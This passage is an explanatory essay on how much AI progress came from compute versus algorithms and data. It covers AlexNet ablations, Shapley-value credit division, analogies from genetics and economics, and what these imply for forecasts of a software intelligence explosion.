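The winning entry had an error of 15.3%, with five guesses allowed per image. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on a larger collection of 15 million images. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, still eight percentage points lower than the runner-up, which also averaged several classifiers.

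Krizhevsky and colleagues give hardware much of the credit. They write that applying convolutional networks to high-resolution images on a large scale had previously taken too much computation, and that the size of their own network was limited mainly by GPU memory and the training time they would tolerate. They expected their results to improve simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

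They also measured the effects of some of the ideas. A small four-layer network with ReLUs reached a target error on its training images six times faster than one with tanh units. At the same ratio, training AlexNet with tanh would have taken about a month. One such run was feasible, but the team had to try many designs and settings, and they say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

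The smaller refinements added little. Normalizing the outputs of neighbouring units lowered the five-guess error by 1.2 points, and letting the pooling regions overlap lowered it by 0.3. Using a second graphics card, which allowed twice as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, also lowered it by 1.2 points. Dropout mattered more, but the paper gives no error rate without it. It reports only that the network overfitted substantially without dropout, and that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

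Depth mattered too. Removing any of the middle layers raised the single-guess error by about two points, although each convolutional layer held at most about 1% of the parameters. But removing a layer also reduced compute. By the dimensions in the paper, the third, fourth and fifth layers each took between a tenth and a fifth of the network's arithmetic. The paper doesn't compare deeper and shallower networks at equal compute, so this result doesn't separate the effect of design from that of compute.

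### Removing one ingredient at a time

The best evidence on what AlexNet needed comes from a later study, *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016). Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas trained a close relative of AlexNet many times, usually changing one thing in each run. They shrank the images to 128 pixels a side so that a run took only a day on one graphics card. The table shows how often the network's top guess was right.

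| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| Tanh in place of ReLU | 40.1% |
| No activation function | 38.9% |
| Half the width, with roughly a quarter of the arithmetic | 41.6% |
| 400,000 training images in place of 1.2 million | 39.3% |

Removing the new activation function lowered accuracy about as much as removing about three quarters of the arithmetic or two thirds of the images. The sizes of those last two cuts are arbitrary, and larger cuts did more damage. Accuracy was only 25.6% with a quarter of the network's width, and only 30.5% with 200,000 images.

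The table also allows a rough estimate of the ReLU's compute-equivalent gain. A ReLU network slightly less than half as wide would match the full-width tanh network, so the gain is about 4. If tanh had raised the original AlexNet's error by the same seven percentage points, its single-guess error on the 2010 competition's images would have been 44.5% instead of 37.5%. That would have been only slightly better than the best earlier method's 45.7%, and AlexNet would probably be far less famous.

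That estimate may be unfair to tanh, because Mishkin and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training steps for both functions, and tanh might have done better with its own settings or more time. But they also used a modern initialization method throughout, which may have helped tanh more than the methods of 2012 would have.

Some remedy for slow learning was clearly useful, but it didn't have to be the ReLU. In the same experiments, a network with the sigmoid, another S-shaped function, failed to learn at all. With batch normalization, a 2015 technique that rescales the signals inside a network, the sigmoid network reached 47.5%, slightly more than the ReLU network without it.

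The last row of the table concerns data, a third factor that people often leave out when they argue about hardware and ideas. The competition's images came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li invented in 2006, according to VentureBeat. Until shortly before AlexNet, collections of labelled images typically held tens of thousands. ImageNet held 15 million, and its creators had ten people vote on each image. Much of this was human work of the kind Brooks has in mind, and neither faster chips nor the ReLU would have supplied it.

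### Modern methods in a network from 1989

Karpathy tested the opposite combination in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (March 2022), where he reproduced the 1989 digit network. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained the original, a small convolutional network with about 9,760 parameters, on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Their training run took three days on a workstation, while Karpathy's took 90 seconds on a laptop.

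The original images seem to be lost, so he used shrunken MNIST digits. The 1989 network had made 102 errors on 2,007 test images, and his copy made 82. He then added modern methods one after another, keeping the network's size fixed, and separately tried more data.

| Version | Errors on 2,007 images |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 1989 network | 82 |
| With the kind of loss used for language models | 87 |
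| Also with the AdamW optimizer | 72 |
| Also with randomly shifted images | 43 |
| Also with dropout and ReLUs | 32 |
| 1989 methods with 50,000 images | 54 |
| All the modern methods with 50,000 images | 24 |

The modern methods removed 50 of the 82 errors. They needed almost four times as much training, which would have stretched the 1989 run from three days to nearly 12. LeCun's team could presumably have waited that long, so they lacked the knowledge for this improvement, not the hardware.

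The extra data required more compute. Karpathy trained the 1989 version for 100 passes through the 50,000 images, about 30 times as many presentations as in the original run. This removed 28 errors and would have taken about three months on the old workstation. Adding the same images to the modern version removed only eight errors, so the credit due to data and compute depends on whether they are added before or after the ideas.

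These error counts are small and seem to come from single runs, so the difference between 32 and 24 could be chance, as could the apparent harm from the new loss. Karpathy also judged every change on the same test images, which probably makes the modern methods look slightly better than they are. The fall from 82 to 32 errors is too large to be explained by chance or by the reuse of test images.

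Some ideas helped little at this size. Replacing tanh with ReLUs brought no substantial gain by itself, although the same change gained seven points in Mishkin and colleagues' much larger network. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that the ReLU's advantage grows with scale. A tiny vision transformer of about the same size and compute did worse than the convolutional network. Karpathy adds that many later inventions, such as the shortcut connections that let signals skip layers, matter only in much larger models. Dropout seems to have helped even in this small network, and he credits it with most of the improvement in the step that added it.

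Karpathy found he was running out of easy improvements and thought that going much further would require a larger network, and so a bigger computer. The 2010 digit-recognition record fits this. Cireşan and colleagues used mostly older methods, but their network had about 1,200 times as many parameters as Karpathy's, and its error rate was 0.35%, compared with 1.2% for his best version. The comparison is loose, because they also had more and sharper images and used more elaborate deformations.

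### The counterfactuals that remain conjecture

Researchers have run old digit-recognition methods on new hardware, put new methods into an old network, and changed single components of a network like AlexNet. None of these experiments combined AlexNet's full scale with only the methods of 1989, which would mean tanh units, the older loss and no dropout. Removing all the newer methods together could hurt performance more than removing each one separately, or could stop a network of that size from learning at all.

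AlexNet would have taken over a year to train on one ordinary processor in 2010, by a rough calculation that assumes each of its two graphics cards was 40 times as fast as such a processor, as in the digit experiments. On an earlier processor 20 times slower, training would have taken more than 20 years. Spreading the work over many machines might have helped, though Cireşan and colleagues considered this hard because communication between computers was slow.

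With better ideas, researchers could have reached AlexNet's accuracy on far less hardware. By 2019, they had cut the compute required by a factor of 44. Training AlexNet on a single late-1990s machine would have taken 20-odd years, but someone at that time with ImageNet and the knowledge of 2019 might have matched its accuracy in about seven months, if the machine had enough memory. But researchers gained much of that knowledge from two decades of experiments, many of them on graphics cards.

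It is also unclear whether the new ideas would have arrived when they did without fast hardware. Dropout helps even in a tiny network, so someone could have discovered it in 1989. The ReLU made almost no difference in a network that small, so a researcher with only small networks would have had little reason to adopt it.

These experiments also don't show what the losing methods could have done with the same attention. The runner-up in 2012 used hand-designed image features, an approach that did not receive a decade of work on graphics-card software afterwards. Sutton's history suggests that the losing methods would have fallen behind anyway. That is plausible because his examples are so consistent, but they are all cases in which the general method won.

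## Can credit be divided when compute and ideas multiply each other?

Switching from an LSTM to a transformer lowers the loss, and so does training with more compute. Someone who does both can measure the total improvement, but there is no single correct way to divide it between the two changes, because how much each one lowers the loss depends on whether the other has already been made.

### Four losses and several answers

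The power laws that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small training runs imply these reducible losses:

| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Modern transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

The right-hand column is an extrapolation to roughly 50,000 times the compute of the experiment's largest run, so its values could be far off. The argument below depends only on their general pattern.

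Suppose a laboratory starts with an LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP and ends with a transformer at 10²² FLOP. If it changes the architecture first, the new architecture lowers the reducible loss by 0.56 and the extra compute then lowers it by 2.03. If it adds the compute first, both reductions are unchanged to two decimal places. The architecture accounts for 22% of the improvement in either order.

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer's share of the improvement depends greatly on the order. The transformer divides the reducible loss by 1.20 if it comes first and by 1.72 if it comes second. The whole improvement is a factor of 4.3, so the transformer's share is 12% in the first case and 37% in the second. Dividing effective compute gives the same shares, because the logarithm of compute is proportional to the logarithm of reducible loss along a power law.

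Measuring the gains in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the total loss, reverses the pattern. With the irreducible loss of 1.9 added back, changing the architecture lowers perplexity from 193 to 110 at the small budget, but only from 25 to 15 at the large one.

A measure can also be all or nothing. Suppose a product works only if the reducible loss is below 1, and getting there takes both changes. Whichever change comes second then appears to deserve all the credit. Winning a competition, as AlexNet did in 2012, is an all-or-nothing outcome.

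| Measure of improvement | Architecture's share if it changes first | Architecture's share if it changes second |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 22% | 22% |
| Logarithm of reducible loss | 12% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 46% | 6% |
| Reducible loss below 1, yes or no | 0% | 100% |

Every row describes the same four networks, but compute and architecture reinforce each other on the logarithmic scale, partly replace each other in perplexity, and hardly interact in plain loss. The agreement in the first row arises only because the fitted gap between the architectures happens to be the same at both budgets. The gap is 0.56 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, grows to 0.64 at 10¹⁹, and returns to 0.56 at 10²². If the larger budget had been 10¹⁹ FLOP, the architecture's share in plain loss would have been 30% or 34%, depending on the order.

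### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, deals with the order by averaging over all of them. For two factors, the architecture's credit is

½ × (improvement when it changes first + improvement when it changes second)

The rule has some appeal because the credits add up to the total improvement, two factors with identical effects get equal credit, and a factor that never makes a difference gets none. In the example, the architecture's Shapley share is 22% when improvement is measured in reducible loss, 25% in its logarithm, 26% in perplexity, and 50% for the yes-or-no outcome.

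An analyst who uses averaging still has to choose a measure, and the result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the factors. Suppose the extra compute came from cheaper chips and higher spending, and the product needed both as well as the transformer. Each of the three necessary factors then gets a third of the credit. The transformer's share falls from a half to a third only because the analyst counted compute as two factors.

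The Shapley value also gives every possible order the same weight, although only one occurred. That may be fair for sharing out a reward, but it is harder to justify as a description of what happened.

Compute gets at least as much Shapley credit as architecture on any measure that never counts a higher loss as better. With two factors, the difference between their Shapley credits equals the difference between what each would have achieved alone, and an LSTM at 10²² FLOP (more compute alone) has a lower loss than a transformer at 10¹⁶ FLOP (the newer architecture alone).

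This ranking needs little extrapolation, because the LSTM's fitted loss matches the small transformer's after only a 15-fold increase in compute, which is the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If compute had grown less than 15-fold, the architecture would have received at least as much credit as compute. The starting budget and the increase in compute therefore determine the ranking, but not the percentages.

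### What the estimate of 60 to 95% means

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the improvement between pairs of language models among four factors: more parameters, more training data, better use of parameters and better use of data. The first two make up compute scaling, and the last two algorithmic progress. They conclude that compute scaling accounts for 60 to 95% of the gains and algorithms for 5 to 40%.

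That range covers the different results for 12 pairs of models. It is not a margin of error around one estimate. Five of the pairs show how much the result varies:

| Earlier model | Later model | Compute scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
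| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Their formula measures algorithms only by date, so the 21% in the third row is the credit for about two years of average progress, whichever architecture the later model used. It doesn't measure the transformer's own contribution. The formula also keeps scaling exponents fixed, which rules out the growing advantage that makes the order so important in the LSTM example.

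The calculation has four factors that can each be old or new, which gives 16 combinations. Only the all-old and all-new combinations are real models, so the formula has to predict how the other 14 would perform, including a 2012 recurrent network with Gopher's size and training data. The Shapley value averages these predictions correctly, but it can't correct errors in the formula.

The split also depends on the choice of measure. The Shapley calculation uses predicted perplexity on a linear scale. Ho and colleagues also give a simpler estimate for 2014 to 2023, in which physical compute grew about a million-fold and algorithms contributed a factor of 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, compute then accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute. That figure doesn't depend on which of the two is credited first, because the formula assumes that algorithms multiply every compute budget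 by the same factor.

Algorithms have a smaller share in the later pairs, but they didn't necessarily improve more slowly. The 2018 transformer and GPT-2, for example, are only about a year apart, and GPT-2 was much larger. Ho and colleagues think the most likely reason for the declining share is that spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved. They are less convinced that innovation slowed, since their measured rate of algorithmic progress doesn't clearly fall after the transformer appeared.

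They also acknowledge that the transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively. In that case, some of the gains credited to scaling depend on the transformer, and no averaging rule can determine which of the two deserves the credit.

Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier applied the same method to image classifiers and given algorithms 25 to 70% of the credit, compute 30 to 55% and data 10 to 30%. Ho and colleagues take this to mean that algorithms and hardware contributed about equally in vision. The results could differ from those for language because the fields differ, or because the studies used different models and measures.

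### The same problem in genetics

Geneticists had this argument long before AI researchers did. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Richard Lewontin (1974) criticised attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. He writes that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, it is fair to count the bricks each man laid. Suppose instead that one man makes the mortar and his partner does all the bricklaying. Comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would then be senseless, because the wall needs both and neither man built a separate part of it.

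The usual way around this is to explain differences between individuals instead of the trait itself. Analysis of variance splits each individual's deviation from the population average into a genetic part, an environmental part, an interaction and a random remainder. Lewontin objects that the result describes only one population at one time. If everyone in a population carries the same genes, genes explain none of the variation, however strongly they affect the trait.

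This effect can be large. In a collection with equal numbers of all four networks, architecture explains about 7% of the variance in reducible loss. If 99% of the networks of each architecture are instead trained at 10¹⁶ FLOP, architecture explains about 66%, even though the four losses are the same.

*Diversity and its causes*, a review of Lewontin's work, discusses whether the standard distribution should be uniform, suited to the researcher's interests, or shaped by history. An analyst of AI progress has a similar choice between using all published models, only the largest ones, or one per laboratory, and each choice can give a different split between compute and ideas.

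Lewontin thinks researchers should study the norm of reaction, a table or curve that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. A set of scaling laws, one for each architecture, is the same kind of object, with architecture in place of genes and compute in place of environment. Once researchers have these curves, assigning percentages of credit to compute and ideas adds no information about how the networks behave.

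His real example is a set of curves showing how well fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome survived at three temperatures. Many of the curves cross, so the best version depends on the temperature. Droppo and Elibol found a similar crossing in speech models, where LSTMs did better than transformers only at small sizes. Where the curves cross, switching from an LSTM to a transformer goes from harmful to helpful. Changing the scale used to measure performance can remove some interactions, but it can't remove a reversal like that.

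Lewontin allows one exception. If the effects of genes and environment simply add, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, so a measurement of it in one population applies to others. The percentage of variance due to genes can still differ between populations. Similarly, the four networks are almost perfectly additive when measured in plain loss, yet architecture's share of the variance moved from 7% to 66%.

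He also warns that when a study finds little interaction, this doesn't justify assuming the effects are additive, because studies often cover a narrow range of environments. The LSTM experiment has this weakness, since it covers only about a tenfold range of compute.

Lewontin's argument has supporters and critics. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, notes wide agreement that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit for a single individual's trait, but allows that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation across a population. In another article, Northcott argues that analysis of variance is a poor way to measure causal strength and proposes an alternative. On this view, comparing the strength of causes can still be reasonable.

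Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples blur the distinction between effects and measurable factors. In AI, training compute is a measurable factor because researchers can count the operations. "Algorithmic progress" in a regression is an effect, the improvement associated with the date, and finding out which methods or datasets caused it takes further work.

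### Causes that can be separated

Some joint causes have separate contributions. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1988), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, begins by asking whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. A physicist can answer this using classical physics, because Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add. The physicist needs to examine only that particle and its surroundings, without comparing it to a population of other particles.

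Training a network has no equivalent of the two force laws. Neither an architecture without compute nor compute without a method of using it produces a loss value. An analyst can still compare changes from a starting point, such as the LSTM at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the result applies only to those changes, and a different starting point may give a different result.

Some parts of AI progress are closer to Sober's particle. The number of operations a company can buy is its budget multiplied by the number of operations per dollar. If the budget grows tenfold and chips deliver ten times as many operations per dollar, each change accounts for half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, whichever comes first.

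### Growth accounting in economics

Economists divide growth between inputs and technology with a method that Robert Solow introduced in 1957. They weight the growth of capital and labour by the share of income that each receives, subtract both from the growth of output, and attribute the rest, called the Solow residual, to technical change. Suppose output grows 3%, capital 4% and labour 1%, and capital receives 30% of income and labour 70%. Capital then contributes 1.2 percentage points and labour 0.7, which leaves a residual of 1.1 points.

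The Solow residual has the same weakness as the date term in a regression on language models, because it contains every improvement that the analyst did not measure as an input. Solow's basic method also assumes that technical change is neutral, meaning it raises output without making either input more useful relative to the other.

Aggregate data may not reveal whether technical change favours one input over another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other, and the bias of technical change measures which input it favours. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* that even a complete record of an economy's market data over time can't separate the two without prior assumptions about how technology changes.

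A standard production formula shows why. Let σ be the elasticity and let k be the growth in capital per worker. Let b be the bias, meaning the growth in capital's efficiency relative to labour's. The ratio of capital's income to labour's income then changes by a factor of

(b × k)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital per worker doubles and the income ratio rises by 20%. Several histories fit these facts equally well:

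| Assumed elasticity σ | Implied change in capital's relative efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | Rises 49% |
| 1.36 | No change |
| 2 | Falls 28% |

An economist who assumes σ = 1.2 concludes that technology favoured capital, while one who assumes σ = 2 concludes from the same data that it favoured labour. More observations along the same path wouldn't show which is right, because technology's bias could also vary over time.

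In these terms, an architecture with a steeper scaling law is a technical change biased towards compute. The economic theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, which have no wages or income shares. But much the same problem arises when compute rises steadily over time, because the measured rate of algorithmic progress then depends on the exponent assumed for compute.

Later economists are less pessimistic. In *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) used simulated economies to find conditions under which both quantities can be estimated reliably. They mainly recommend estimating the production formula together with the equations that describe how firms choose their inputs. Feder (2025) uses a related formula to separate three effects of technology on output in a panel of 32 OECD countries: the general level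 of productivity, the bias towards labour or capital, and how well the two inputs work together.

These methods get their extra information from assumptions about the form of production and the behaviour of firms, so the estimates are good if the assumptions are. AI researchers can often do better because they can train an old architecture with a new compute budget. Economists can't run the equivalent experiment of giving the workers of 1957 today's machines.

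### When dividing the credit is reasonable

Growth accounting works best over short periods, when each input changes only a little, and the same is true of dividing credit between compute and architecture. Suppose a laboratory using 10¹⁹ FLOP switches from the older transformer to the modern one and quadruples its compute in the same year. By the fitted curves, the architecture's share of the credit on a logarithmic scale is 21% if it changes first and 24% if it changes second, a difference too small to matter for many purposes.

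A change can be large even over a short period. If the laboratory moved from an LSTM to the modern transformer in that year, the architecture's share would be 74% or 81%, compared with 12% or 37% over the millionfold increase in the earlier example. The short-period shares are reasonable for that year, but it would be a mistake to apply them to the decade.

An analyst can also credit each change in the order it happened. If compute grew from 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the trend value for 2017, then the transformer replaced the LSTM, and then compute grew to 10²², the architecture gets about 23% of the logarithmic improvement. This convention is clear and uses only the order that occurred. But it credits compute with all the gains from scaling after the switch, including about 14% of the total that comes from the transformer's steeper curve. Someone could reasonably want to credit that 14% to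 the architecture.

Credit is easiest to divide when two improvements hardly interact. Ho and colleagues describe Koch and colleagues' comparison of programs that solve linear programming problems, a type of optimization problem. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made the programs about 9 times faster and better hardware made them about 20 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 180 times. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of that speedup, whichever improvement is counted first.

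Even in this case, the division of credit depends on the measure used. Suppose a problem originally took 180 hours to solve and now takes one, because both the algorithm and the hardware improved. If the algorithm improved first, it saved 160 of the 179 hours, or 89%. If it improved second, it saved eight hours, or 4%. The order therefore matters for working out which improvement saved more computer time, but not for comparing rates of progress.

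Researchers can sometimes avoid percentages. Ho and colleagues also describe a "time leap challenge" by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who tested programs for solving logical satisfiability problems. They ran 2019 programs on 1999 hardware, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so on that set, 20 years of better software helped about as much as 20 years of better hardware. The result is easy to interpret because it compares what each change achieved alone.

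The LSTM example has the same design, and in it increasing compute alone helps much more than changing the architecture alone. This is partly because the example compares one change of architecture with a millionfold increase in compute. A fair comparison of "hardware" and "ideas" would first require deciding how much of each to include.

### Questions that have definite answers

"How much of the improvement was due to compute?" is not a well-posed question, because two people could agree about the result of every possible experiment and still disagree about the answer. In the example, they could both know all four losses exactly and give the architecture anything from 6% to 46% of the credit, without either making a mistake. The question has one answer once a measure, a starting point, an end point and a rule for the order of the changes are specified, but that answer depends partly on the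 rule.

Questions about what would happen after a particular change usually need no such rule. One example is how well the language-modelling methods of 2023 would have worked with the compute of 2012. The answer depends on what "the compute of 2012" means, which could be the budget of a typical notable run, the largest run anyone attempted, or the largest anyone could have afforded. Gundlach and colleagues' trend for notable runs, extended back to 2012, gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. According to their fits, the modern transformer is about 9 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM at that budget, compared with about 3,600 times at the 2023 budget.

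The value of 9 is extrapolated to slightly below the range of the fits, but researchers could easily check it because the runs would be small. They would have to specify whether the training text is also from 2012, how much tuning each method gets, and whether performance means loss or something else.

Asking what would have happened by 2023 if compute had stayed at its 2012 level is a different question, because the answer depends on which methods researchers would have found with less compute, as well as how well those methods would have worked. It has no definite answer unless we specify what would have stopped compute from growing. A ban on large training runs would have left researchers free to do many small ones, while a halt in chip production would have limited the small runs too.

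Several other questions are well posed once someone fills in the details:

| Question | What it needs |
|---|---|
| How much compute would an old method need to match a new model? | A target performance that the old method can reach, and the amount of tuning allowed |
| How much worse would a model be without the transformer? | A budget, and a replacement such as the 2017 LSTM or the xLSTM |
| How much would ten times more compute help? | A starting budget, a method, and whether developers may rebalance model size and data |
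| Would more compute or a new method have helped a laboratory more? | The laboratory's budget and method, and the size of each change |
| Which was the better investment? | All of the above, the cost of each change, and the value of the improvement |

The fourth question has a clear answer for an LSTM at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the compute trend for 2017. Its fitted reducible loss is 2.30. Ten times as much compute would lower that to 1.97, while switching to the modern transformer would lower it to 1.65. The transformer therefore helps more than any increase in compute smaller than about 135-fold, whichever measure of loss someone prefers. But these losses aren't enough to answer the fifth question, because a laboratory that already knows about the transformer can adopt it cheaply, while one that doesn't has to pay for the search, including the ideas that fail.

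Some well-posed questions can't be answered with confidence. Researchers could train a 2017 LSTM with 10²² FLOP and measure its loss, at considerable expense, but they can't rerun 2012 to 2023 with smaller computers to see which ideas would appear.

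## What follows for forecasts and for limits on compute?

Forecasters need to estimate how fast AI would improve if computing hardware stopped growing. This matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms ever faster on roughly the same chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this feedback loop could overcome the diminishing returns to research. Such an explosion would be faster and harder to govern than one that needed new chips and factories, according to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). But if past algorithmic gains came largely from growing compute, the loop may be weaker than the historical record suggests.

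### The returns parameter

In many models of the explosion, the outcome depends on a number called r, the returns to software research. Researchers commonly estimate it as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1, doubling the total research effort to date doubles efficiency. If r is 2, it quadruples efficiency.

An explosion requires r to be above 1. The reason can be seen in a standard formula for innovation, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to software:

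(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, A. On the right, E is research effort, θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If A and E have both grown at steady rates, the two powers on the right must offset each other, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. The growth rate of A divided by that of E, r, is therefore λ/β.

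Once AI systems do the research, better software also increases research effort. In the simplest case, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress speeds up with each improvement if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

### Davidson's correction

Scale-dependent advances can make estimates of r too high. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In the example, researchers discover mixture of experts when the largest training runs use 10²² FLOP, and it improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1. Once runs grow to 10²⁵ FLOP, it improves efficiency by a factor of 4. An analyst who calculates r from the factor of 4 attributes to research a gain that mostly came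 from larger runs. In a software explosion, compute would hardly grow, so the gain would stay near 1.1.

Davidson accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but he thinks the effect is small if companies compare each new model with a recent one. His main example, which is also invented, has a company train one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, according to their scaling curve. The measured gain is therefore 3.3, which he rounds to 3.

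To remove the bias, the company would train the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP and find how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match that smaller model. In the example, the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the corrected gain is a factor of 2.5.

The example is reasonable given the measured advances. A gain that rises from 2.5 to 3.3 when compute triples grows as about C^0.26. The gain from mixture of experts grows as roughly C^0.10, so tripling compute would raise it by about 12%. The transformer's gain over the LSTM, with the transformer's budget fixed, grows as about C^0.39, so tripling compute would raise it by about 53%.

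More frequent comparisons reduce the bias further, because compute grows less between them. If the company in the example measured its progress every three months, the inflation over the year would fall from 33% to about 7%. The bias builds up over the years if the baseline stays fixed, as when every new model is compared with an LSTM, but not if the baseline is updated each time, because each new baseline already includes the previous advances.

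Even a small correction can matter when r is close to 1. The table is based on the assumption that research inputs triple each year. Yearly factors are converted into growth rates by taking logarithms.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the number comes from | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Small experiments at fixed compute | 0.43 |
| 2.5 | Davidson's example, corrected | 0.83 |
| 3.3 | Davidson's example, uncorrected | 1.10 |
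| 10 | Anson Ho's best guess for all training | 2.1 |

With these inputs, the correction lowers r from just above the threshold of 1 to just below it. An uncorrected estimate would have to be at least 1.3 to stay above 1 after the correction.

Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress. His reply also defends the published estimates of r less well. Many of them use the roughly threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found in models from 2012 to 2023, and that gain could include years of growing returns to the transformer.

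Testing his view would require a company to publish the scaling curve of its older algorithms and the performance of its newer ones at the older compute budget, ideally for several generations of models. Estimating r would also require figures for the growth of its research staff and experimental compute. Companies have published little of this. In November 2026 OpenAI shared how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time and called on others to do the same, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Perplexity figures alone can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger runs, so companies would also need to publish compute figures and tests of new methods at old budgets.

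### Finding ideas on fixed hardware

Davidson's correction holds compute fixed when the company tests the new algorithms, but the company found those algorithms while its compute was growing. If researchers needed the extra compute to find them, even the corrected gain overstates the progress they would make with fixed hardware. Josephson therefore considers a software explosion less likely. However, the transformer took little compute to develop.

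AI researchers would also have to share the available chips. If a laboratory split the same compute among a thousand times as many experiments, the gain from an advance like the transformer would be about one-fifteenth as large in each experiment, and the gain from one like mixture of experts would be about half as large. The laboratory could run fewer, larger experiments instead, but then most of its AI researchers would have to choose and interpret experiments rather than run them.

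It is not yet known whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model suggests that compute and research labour are substitutes, so enough AI researchers could keep progress going. When they account for the growing size of the models researchers need to experiment on, the result reverses, and a shortage of compute would eventually limit progress no matter how many researchers there were. Neither result is strong, because the data come from only four companies.

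### For or against an explosion

James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, argues in its August essay that scale dependence could count for or against an intelligence explosion. The argument against one is that progress at constant compute has been slower than researchers thought, and the future will probably resemble the past. The argument for one is that scale dependence makes the past a worse guide. If each level of compute makes different algorithms worth finding, those available at 10³² FLOP could be far more numerous or powerful than those at 10²⁷. An explosion that began after such a scale-up might go much further than past progress suggests.

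Readers of the LessWrong post *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* disagreed in the same way. One argued that because two advances had produced most of the gain, the finding was strong evidence against a software-only explosion. Another replied that if two advances had contributed so much, nobody knows how much a third would add.

Tillman's second argument mainly makes the forecast more uncertain. That raises the probability of an explosion for someone whose best estimate of r is well below 1, because more of the plausible range then lies above 1, and lowers it for someone whose estimate is well above 1. The argument also depends on compute growing first, so it gives little reason to expect an explosion on today's hardware.

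In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho says he thinks software now improves about tenfold a year, not threefold, and that this should raise estimates of r several-fold. By the formula above, it would only roughly double them, because log 10 is about 2.1 times log 3. He also notes that the models used to estimate r overstate it because they leave out the growth of training compute as a source of software progress.

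Growing compute would have to account for just over half of the tenfold yearly gain, on a logarithmic scale, to cancel the increase. Nobody has measured that share for current models. Ho calls the net effect unclear, though he now considers an explosion less likely than before. He puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%.

Ho thinks AI researchers might get around the bottleneck by finding many scale-invariant advances, or scale-dependent ones that help a great deal at existing budgets. He suspects both are hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already. He sees better data as a more promising route, because companies might be able to build better training tasks without larger runs. It's unclear how much this could help, and the gains might also depend on scale.

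Recent evidence from Anthropic doesn't settle the question. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, the research organisation METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

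An old scale-dependent advance can't easily explain this acceleration. If compute grows at a steady rate, an advance whose gain follows a power law adds to progress at a steady rate, so it produces no acceleration. But Anthropic's compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show what would happen on fixed hardware. Critics also point out that Anthropic withheld much of the data from the public report and that its spending on compute has grown faster than its models' capabilities.

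The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical in September 2026. He estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he says better data could change this.

### How quickly a cap on training runs would erode

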